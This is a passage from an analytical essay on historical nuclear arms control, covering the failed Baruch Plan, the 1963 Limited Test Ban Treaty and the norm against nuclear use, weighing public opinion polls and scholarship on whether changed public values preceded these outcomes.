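| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
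| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

### Why the talks failed

The two governments could not agree on who should take the first risk. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that under Baruch's proposal, the United States would reduce its stockpile only after each stage of international control was in place, but the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and laboratories near the start. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ore, and that the United States wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposed sequence was just as lopsided, since the United States would lose its bombs within three months and have no way of knowing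 whether a Soviet factory was building some.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe doubt that any compromise on monitoring was available. They find it hard to imagine inspections that Moscow would not have seen as a threat to its existence but that were still thorough enough to reassure Washington. The difficulty is smaller for activities that other countries can detect from outside, such as large nuclear tests. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a secret bomb programme offered an enormous payoff, and the other side might not catch it for years. This is close to the case in which caring moderately more about foreigners hardly lowers the threshold for cooperation.

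Baruch made matters worse by concentrating on the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the UN itself would probably collapse. By telling Americans that the veto issue was essential, Baruch also made it harder for himself to compromise.

In July 1946 Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. That autumn the commission's scientific committee reported that it had found no technical reason to think control impossible, but it had set aside the question of whether governments would accept control. At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission. As Wu recounts, the commission turned down twelve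 Soviet amendments in 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. The American stockpile had meanwhile grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

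Neither government seems to have wanted an agreement on terms the other might accept. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He moved a little in late 1946, when he approved a request from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to add permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Their cables, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest a tactical reason, as Molotov had reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving control out. The Wilson Center cautions that the two men's close attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

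American officials also had little enthusiasm for international control. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to lead for decades without a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and continued the talks for propaganda.

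### What Americans thought

About two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of it. In surveys the next month, about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, although about 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

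The October answers are less contradictory than they look. A promise never to use the bomb would have let the United States keep its stockpile, factories and secrets, while control through the Security Council would have given the Soviet Union a say over all three. Americans could sincerely hope that nobody would ever drop another bomb and still refuse to give up any control to prevent it.

The subject was also not much on their minds. When Gallup asked that month what the country's most important problem would be in the year ahead, 42% said jobs, 32% strikes and other labour troubles, 7% world peace, and only 2% control of the atomic bomb (Jackson, 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*).

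The best evidence on the reasons for such numbers comes from national surveys in June and August 1946, just after Baruch's and Gromyko's speeches and around the American bomb tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) reported that in the August survey, 98% of people had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Those who could say overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners, so part of the opposition rested on a misunderstanding. Most opponents had also just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have the bomb, and many did not connect the two answers.

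Half the people in the survey said they were not worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Few of the unworried thought it was harmless. Most said they could do nothing about it, they were too busy, or it was the government's problem. One man said he was picking apples at a dollar a bushel and had no need to worry.

People endorsed international cooperation in general. Large majorities rejected isolation and the use of military force to make other countries obey. Those who knew of the UN agreed that it should be able to settle disputes between the United States and other countries. But when Eberhart turned to particular decisions, these principles did not guide people's views. A majority opposed a loan to Britain, an ally, because they thought Britain already owed too much and America could not afford the loan. The public's main complaint about American foreign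 policy was that the government was "giving in" too much.

This makes the 52% who favoured an international police force in a 1946 Gallup poll less impressive. Some of them probably approved of the idea but would have opposed any treaty that put it into practice. Time reported a later Gallup poll in which 70% wanted the country to go on making atomic bombs, up from 61% in May 1946, even though the share who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea had fallen from 69% to 55%.

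### The atomic scientists' campaign

Scientists began warning of an arms race before Hiroshima. In the Jeffries Report of 1944, physicists on the bomb project accepted a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and to work for international supervision of atomic energy. About thirty scientists came to Washington to lobby between October and December 1945, while others wrote articles, gave interviews and spoke on the radio. In November, a group at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee called for control "with teeth in it", placed above national sovereignty. According to Inkstick, an online security magazine, four Oak Ridge scientists then wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, to ask how a world government might come about, and received more than a hundred replies.

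The campaign had more success with officials than with the public. Oppenheimer put many of the movement's ideas into the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and Lilienthal's board could not have designed the plan without a physicist. The public respected the scientists and seems to have accepted their prediction that other countries would soon build the bomb. Far fewer people accepted that there was no defence against it. More than a third of the public expected America to develop a defence before anyone else had the bomb, often because of their faith in American science. The scientists also had little success explaining that there was no single atomic "secret" to guard, since the basic physics was already public.

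The scientists spent much of their effort fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States. The historian Barton Bernstein judges that in 1946 they gave this far more thought than the American plan for international control. When Truman appointed Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective response.

Public pressure led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Only 17% of the public supported Security Council control, so this pressure probably came from scientists, commentators and a general feeling that somebody should do something about the bomb, rather than from popular demand for the kind of scheme Baruch later proposed. A president could satisfy that general feeling by opening negotiations.

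Zaidi and Dafoe find that elite opinion still mattered most, and that some powerful officials supported international control for tactical reasons. These officials wanted credit for trying and expected the Soviet Union to be blamed if the talks failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Baruch worried about even the smallest shifts in public support for his proposals. Such politicians care what voters think, but they mostly want a position voters will like, and a failed negotiation could provide one as well as a treaty could.

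### The spy scare of February 1946

In February 1946, a month before Acheson's committee finished its report, news broke of Soviet atomic spies in Canada and the United States. Groves may have leaked the story, though some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Support for international control fell sharply among officials and the public. More people wanted the military to run atomic energy at home, and Truman, following opinion, declined to back civilian control. Some scientists retreated too, as rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate Oak Ridge.

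Support that falls so sharply after one news story looks like opinion on a single issue, with no firm values behind it. Americans also learned something true and relevant from the spy reports about the other party to any agreement, and someone who cared as much about Russians as about their own neighbours might reasonably have decided that a treaty with Stalin was unsafe. The Soviet Union also missed a deadline over Iran that winter, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March, so nobody can separate the effect of the spy reports from that of worsening relations in general.

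The October 1945 poll is better evidence of shallow support, because it came before the scare and already showed only 17% in favour of Security Council control. The scare seems to have turned people away from a vague hope of cooperation, and few had ever backed a definite scheme. The scare's effect on domestic policy did not last. In July 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission after all, but barred it from exchanging industrial information with foreign countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

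### Opinion in the Soviet Union

No comparable polls exist for the Soviet Union, so nobody knows what its citizens thought of the bomb or the Baruch Plan. They had just been through a far more destructive war than Americans had, and many may have wanted any arrangement that would prevent another, but they had no way to influence policy. Stalin decided atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom. The government also controlled what the public read. In October 1946, for example, *Pravda* printed a speech in which Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly.

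Any pressure for a more flexible Soviet policy had to come from inside the government. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, urged Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, to take a more active line because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. His advice may have helped to produce the inspection proposal that Stalin approved four weeks later. If so, one well-placed scientist influenced Soviet policy more than any change in public values could have.

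### Unchanged values or unacceptable risk

There is a fair case from this episode that values must change first. Surveys on the bomb, the British loan and concessions to other countries all indicate that Americans had not come to care more about foreigners in any way that governed their choices, and no effective agreement followed.

This failure fits the strong claim, but it also fits rival explanations, one of which has better evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not allow inspectors into the country. American officials wanted to keep their bombs while there was any risk of war. Neither position depended on what the public felt. If 80% of Americans had backed the Acheson–Lilienthal report in 1946, Truman might have sent a more accommodating negotiator and the quarrel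 over the veto might never have started, but Stalin would still have been building a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes that might have made agreement possible. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, or the two powers might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or been equal in military strength. The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force, or policymakers might have worried far more about an arms race decades ahead. Only the last is plainly a change in what people care about, and it concerns officials rather than the public. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. His death would have changed the Soviet leadership without changing public values in either country.

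Values may partly explain why Stalin and Baruch refused to take the risk, since both arguably put national power first. A leader who cared about the other country's people as much as his own would have had less reason to want the bomb. But this explanation concerns the values of a handful of leaders rather than those of the public. It also leaves out fear, since a leader with no wish to attack anyone might still refuse to disarm before a rival he could not inspect.

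Even if Stalin had accepted the American terms, American public opinion might still have stopped the plan. Baruch had promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would disclose nothing without safeguards and that no agreement would take effect without the consent of Congress. Congress would therefore have had to approve a treaty giving up the bomb, though voters overwhelmingly opposed giving the UN control of it. Truman might have won voters over, perhaps by explaining that control did not mean giving away the secret, but the talks failed before he had to try.

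## The nuclear test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, but they accepted this limit on their own weapons programmes after nine years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. The treaty therefore seems to strongly support the view that public values must change first.

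### From Castle Bravo to the moratorium

The alarm began with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, a military analysis that May found the explosion had contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Radioactive dust fell on 236 Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

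Scientists supplied much of the protesters' evidence. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. A particular worry was strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and lodges in children's growing bones and teeth.

In December 1958 a citizens' committee and university scientists in St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. These teeth form around the time of birth, so the strontium-90 in them indicates how much the child was absorbing then. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss and the committee published in *Science* in November 1961, showed levels rising among children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed about fifty times as much in children born around 1963 as in those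 born before large-scale testing. The survey could not show that any child had fallen ill, but it gave parents a figure for the strontium-90 already in their children's bodies. In November 1961, the month the first results appeared, tens of thousands of American women also demonstrated under the name Women Strike for Peace.

President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing but was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests and denied that they harmed anyone. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. The resulting moratorium lasted from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed, first underground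 and then in the atmosphere, and the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide, because its debris drifts across borders and distant instruments pick up its pressure wave. A small underground explosion may produce only a tremor that looks like an earthquake. The Geneva scientists thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

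American tests that autumn seemed to show that underground explosions were much harder to identify. This was partly a mistake, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The United States insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, then 8 to 10. Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Khrushchev never offered more than 3.

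Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for such deadlocks. An agreement is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating without exposing so much else that it gives the other side a military advantage. For an agreement without inspectors, their model gives the condition

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has failed so far, and δ again the weight given to the future. S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who is caught, and k is the cost of trying. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose. If detection is certain, he stands to lose δS. If it is impossible, he stands to lose only δλS,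 which is a tenth as much when λ is 0.1.

For atmospheric tests τ was close to 1, so neither side needed inspectors. For small underground tests it was much lower, and inspectors could raise it only by travelling around the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that Soviet negotiators regarded compulsory inspection as espionage. The fear had some basis, according to a secret American paper of 1963, since access to Soviet territory might help the United States find targets. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Yet in 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose. This suggests that it weighed the risks of inspection rather than rejecting it on principle.

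The theory is less convincing about the last stage of the bargaining, when the two sides were only a few visits apart. A few more visits could hardly have exposed much more, although the two sides also disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do. American politics was also an obstacle. A private count in May 1963 found that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short in the Senate. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks have such influence only because governments cannot offer them enough inspection. That may be true of senators who feared Soviet cheating, but it does not fit the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces. They wanted to continue testing "in all environments" to keep American weapons superior, so they would have had reason to oppose even a perfectly verified ban.

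### Whether opinion led the government or followed it

Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national and 18 state polls and found that Americans thought of the test ban as two questions. Most opposed stopping American tests while the Soviet Union continued, and most supported an agreement to stop together. In March 1955, 80% opposed ending American hydrogen bomb tests, but well over half of them liked the idea of an agreement among all countries. Graham adds the 15% who wanted American tests to stop anyway and puts support for a mutual ban at 65%.

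Pollsters could get opposite results by changing the question, as the April 1957 and April 1958 polls below show. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, which collects most of these figures, notes that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik between those two polls. Graham's explanation, that the change in question produced the different results, is better supported because many people had given both answers in a single interview in 1955.

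| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | Should all countries agree to stop hydrogen bomb tests? | 65% | 27% |
| April 1957 | Should the United States stop if all other nations do? | 64% | 28% |
| April 1958 | Should the United States stop testing? | 28% | 60% |
| July 1963 | Do you favour a test ban agreement with the Russians? | 73% | 17% |
| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% | 18% |
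| October 1966 | Was signing the treaty a good idea? | 75% | 8% |

The July 1963 poll appeared a week before the final talks began in Moscow, and therefore before Kennedy's campaign for ratification. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, by the pollster Louis Harris (1963), reported that 47% approved without conditions and 26% wanted safeguards, such as inspection. The August figure is lower, partly because 21% had no opinion about the actual treaty. The questions differ too much to measure the campaign's effect, but Kennedy clearly did not create the majority. He may have won over some of those who had wanted safeguards, since support reached 80% or more in other polls during the ratification debate.

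He may not have needed the campaign to win the Senate either. On 29 July, a week before the signing, officials were already predicting 80 to 83 votes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 to 19. Graham still thinks public support mattered at this stage. Twenty-three senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related questions, and with about a dozen more they could have defeated the treaty. Once polls showed how popular it was, they had little to gain from a long fight.

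Public opinion sometimes followed policy. In March 1960, more than a year into the moratorium, 51% of people in a Minnesota poll thought resuming tests was a poor idea. This was the only majority against American testing that Graham found, and it disappeared within a year. College-educated Americans came to favour a ban more than other Americans did, but only after Eisenhower's policy had begun to change in 1957.

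A majority for a mutual ban therefore existed at least eight years before the treaty, but it did not guide the government's decision. Graham reports that when Kennedy decided to seek a limited treaty, neither his staff nor his pollster had noticed how many people wanted a mutual ban. Kennedy learned of this support later from crowds' responses to his speeches, and some advisers believed that he then regretted not having sought a ban on all tests. This account rests partly on interviews from the late 1980s, and the advisers may have remembered Kennedy as bolder than he was.

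### Protest, the missile crisis and the spread of weapons

Historians disagree about how much credit protesters deserve. Wittner, in *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, gives them a great deal, describing a "remarkable worldwide uprising against nuclear weapons" that culminated in the first significant arms control agreements. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), is more specific about how protest can work. It can threaten a president at elections, win allies in Congress, or strengthen officials who already want to negotiate.

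The record of the 1950s best supports the last of these. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Both men were thinking mainly about opinion abroad, which polls of Americans do not measure. Before Bravo, the idea of a ban had made no progress. In 1952, when hardly anyone was protesting, the science adviser Vannevar Bush proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, but Truman went ahead with the first one.

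Pursuing a test ban through elections worked badly. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, called for a halt to hydrogen bomb tests in 1956, and many voters thought he meant the United States should stop alone. Graham thinks campaigners who demanded a moratorium and dwelt on fallout repeated Stevenson's mistake and hid the broad support for a mutual ban.

Protest also cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963. The United States had offered much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev refused it each time. He changed his mind in the spring of 1963, and American demonstrators are unlikely to have been the cause. Verification cannot explain the date either, since atmospheric tests were easy to detect throughout this period.

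The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better candidate for what produced the treaty. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone would probably not have been enough. The essay attributes the treaty to the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Graham finds little evidence that the crisis changed what Americans thought about a test ban. Its main effect was on Kennedy and Khrushchev, who began to correspond about a ban.

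Both governments also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy had supported a test ban for this reason since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He worried most about China, while Soviet leaders worried about West Germany. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling. But a country could still develop a bomb by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the limited ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though they thought it "worth a try".

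The superpowers also gave up little by signing the treaty. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large devices underground, and the Joint Chiefs accepted the ban only on conditions that included more underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Protest was probably the main reason fallout became an embarrassment that both governments wanted to end, but the missile crisis, the quarrel with China and the option of testing underground better explain why they signed when they did.

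### What the treaty changed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and their conduct gives some idea of what the others might have done without it. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific over the following decade or so, and China carried out 23, the last in 1980. The comparison is imperfect, because both countries were still developing their first weapons. But the treaty very probably changed what the superpowers did, since they had tested heavily in the atmosphere as recently as 1962 and the American Joint Chiefs wanted to continue.

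Fallout declined quickly. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, and that by 2000 it was about a twentieth of that. The decline would have spared some lives, though nobody can say how many. A tentative 2001 American government study concluded that fallout from earlier tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

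The arms race continued underground. Burr and Montford think the treaty even made it easier, by making underground tests routine and little noticed. Some of these tests leaked radiation, and the Soviet Union was the worst offender, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. The treaty forbids underground explosions that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, and Graham counts many violations. He suggests that American critics of arms control rarely pursued them because the treaty was popular. The central ban nevertheless survived the renewed tension of the 1980s and outlasted Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Soviet Union.

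### Fear of fallout or new values

Some campaigners did ask for new values. The manifesto that Bertrand Russell issued in 1955, which Einstein also signed, urged people to set aside their loyalties and think of themselves as "members of a biological species". If many Americans had come to think this way, their attitudes to the Soviet Union should have softened, but they did not. In July 1957, 80% of Minnesotans thought Russia would break a test ban. In November 1963, after the treaty had taken effect, 73% of Americans still did not think that signing it meant Russia had become more peaceful. In July 1963, when most people endorsed a ban, 82% also approved of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing.

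Fear for children better explains the protests. It required no new values, since parents already cared about their children and only had to learn that strontium-90 was in the milk. Between 1955 and 1961, the share of Americans who could explain what fallout was rose from 17% to 56%, the largest increase in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear subject. Kennedy appealed to the same fear when he presented the treaty on television, speaking of children with leukaemia and "the malformation of even one baby".

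But fear of fallout explains less about the wider public's views. By 1957, just over half of Americans thought fallout was a real danger, but 61% did not believe in 1961 that the air held enough radiation to harm anyone. In polls between 1958 and 1963, only 10 to 20% gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. These figures may be too low, since some people who told Harris only that they wanted tests to end may have had fallout in mind. Stronger evidence is that 65% already favoured a mutual ban in March 1955, when few people knew what fallout was. Most of these supporters probably just wanted both sides to stop testing, and did not want their own side to stop first.

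The decline in public concern after the treaty also suggests that people had reacted to a particular danger. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how American concern about nuclear weapons faded after 1963, although the weapons remained and testing continued underground. The end of visible fallout was not the only cause, since the Vietnam War also drew campaigners away. But a public that had come to reject nuclear weapons on principle would probably have objected more to the underground tests.

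This is strong evidence against the claim that every effective agreement needs a prior change in public values, at least for American values. Soviet citizens had no means of pressing their government either way. The treaty is much weaker evidence about intrusive agreements, because it lasted without requiring either superpower to admit inspectors.

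## Public attitudes and the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although states built about 125,000 warheads over the next seven decades. No treaty that the nuclear powers have accepted forbids them to use these weapons, so if a rule holds them back, it is a norm. Non-use is therefore a test of whether a norm can restrain governments for decades when much of the public does not firmly share it.

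### What officials said in private

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that a taboo against nuclear weapons helps explain why nobody has used them since 1945. Deterrence, the usual explanation, holds that each side fears the other's retaliation. This does not easily explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands War, or why the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, since neither opponent could have retaliated in kind. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them, as China did in Korea in 1950, perhaps because they did not expect a nuclear response.

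She claims only that the taboo made use less likely, not that it was the sole cause of non-use or even explains most of it. To test this, she looks at how American officials argued. If only practical concerns mattered, they should have talked about targets, stockpiles and retaliation. If there was a taboo, some should also have said that using the bomb was wrong, or that they could not use it because other people thought it was wrong.

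American officials gave military, political and moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that the stockpile was too small to use outside Europe and that Korea offered few good targets. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that an atomic attack would outrage world opinion even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing, because the bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

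Eisenhower had no qualms about using atomic weapons in the Korean War. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, and he thought they would be a cheap way to end the war. In March he agreed with Dulles, his Secretary of State, that they somehow had to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles admitted that, given world opinion at the time, "we could not use an A-bomb". This is Tannenwald's best evidence that a norm against nuclear use constrained leaders, because both men disliked the norm and were speaking privately to their advisers, so they had little reason to exaggerate how much it constrained them. But that May the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether the norm would have stopped Eisenhower.

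By the Vietnam War, some senior officials had come to share the norm against using nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first. In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen showed State Department planners several hypothetical devices, including one in which a nuclear explosion would hurl conventional explosives at the enemy and have "only conventional effects on the target". The planners rejected every design, even one in which the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States.

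Nixon probably did not think nuclear weapons were wrong. In 1969 his staff planned a major escalation, Operation Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests in October. The protesters were marching against the war and knew nothing of the plan, so the episode shows that public anger can stop an escalation, but not that the public would have objected to the nuclear strikes themselves.

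American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons in the Gulf War of 1991. When Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President Bush had decided not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. This was an easy test of the nuclear taboo, since the coalition could win without them. The coalition did destroy Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians died of disease and lack of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald suggests that the taboo may have made such destruction easier to accept by drawing attention to nuclear weapons and away from others.

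Cohen's failure and the bombing of Iraq suggest that the norm was against nuclear explosions themselves and depended only loosely on the number of people killed. The United States dropped the equivalent of dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam while its officials called nuclear weapons unthinkable. Officials could therefore adopt the norm without coming to care much more about foreigners, even though proponents of the values-first view usually have that kind of change in mind.

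### Deterrence and the fear of precedent

Defenders of the deterrence explanation can account for more of this history than Tannenwald's examples suggest. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that deterrence can work because retaliation would do unbearable damage or because an adversary seems likely to carry out its threat. A state considering a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons may still fear that country's allies, or fear that the attack would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons later. A government worried about that precedent could have decided against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam or Iraq purely out of self-interest.

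Tannenwald answers that this worry hardly appears in the records of the Korean War, when officials talked far more about public revulsion. She says it became prominent only in the 1960s, when officials began to fear that more countries would get the bomb. For the Gulf War, she concedes that the taboo and the fear of consequences are hard to separate. In a later article, she noted that people who explain state behavior by rational self-interest could easily accept that a taboo exists. Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, so every state has an obvious interest in a convention against using them. The institutions-first side could also accept a taboo of that kind.

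Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between the superpowers after the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean War. Records from later wars against countries without nuclear weapons show that moral objections, fear of public reaction and fear of a wider war were all present, but not how much each one mattered.

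How long restraint may last depends on its cause. Goddard and Larkin consider low-yield nuclear weapons with precise guidance, which would do less damage and might kill fewer civilians. Such weapons could make nuclear use more likely if states hold back because nuclear war is so destructive or kills so many civilians, but they should change little if states hold back because the weapons are nuclear. The planners who turned Cohen away held back because the weapon was nuclear, but they left office long ago.

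### Survey experiments on the public

Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945, but by 1954, according to Tannenwald, American opinion had settled against using nuclear weapons first, before most policymakers took the same view. But polls about first use in general do not measure what people would accept in a particular war. Since about 2010, political scientists have studied this with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of one story and compare the answers.

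The experiments test whether people's views on using nuclear weapons change with the costs and benefits. People who hold a taboo should not easily change their minds for such reasons, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think that Using Nuclear Weapons is a Taboo* (2011) explained. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on the terrorist group al-Qaeda. Respondents preferred conventional weapons if all else was equal, but a majority would approve of a nuclear strike that offered a military advantage.

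Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, presented Americans with a choice similar to Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks the United States after American sanctions, and a ground war begins. The president can either continue the war, which the United States would win after losing another 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Nearly 60% approved of a strike that would kill two million Iranians, according to *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, though slightly fewer than half preferred it to the ground war. In a version where the bomb would kill 100,000, more than half preferred it.

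Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They found the French as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, the Israelis at least as willing, and the British less so. In the survey's scenario, as Battistelli and Farruggia describe it in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (2025), terrorists in Libya are preparing a chemical attack on the respondent's own capital that would claim about 3,000 victims. A conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying their laboratory and a nuclear strike a 90% chance, and either would cause 2,700 casualties.

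The numbers make this a fairly clean test. Adding the casualties of the strike to those expected from an attack that might still happen gives

conventional strike: 2,700 + 0.55 × 3,000 = 4,350

nuclear strike: 2,700 + 0.10 × 3,000 = 3,000

Anyone who counts only casualties should choose the nuclear strike, although it does no better than leaving the terrorists alone. A person would choose the conventional strike only if they objected to the nuclear weapon itself or worried about what its use would lead to, and many people evidently did neither.

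Joshua Schwartz's *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024) reports three experiments in the United States and one in India that varied which country carried out a nuclear strike. People approved of a strike by an ally or partner as readily as one by their own government, and thought it just as moral. They approved less of nuclear strikes by other countries, but they were also less willing to let those countries use conventional weapons. Writing in Lawfare, Schwartz put support for strikes by foreign countries at 37 to 54%. None of the targets had nuclear weapons.

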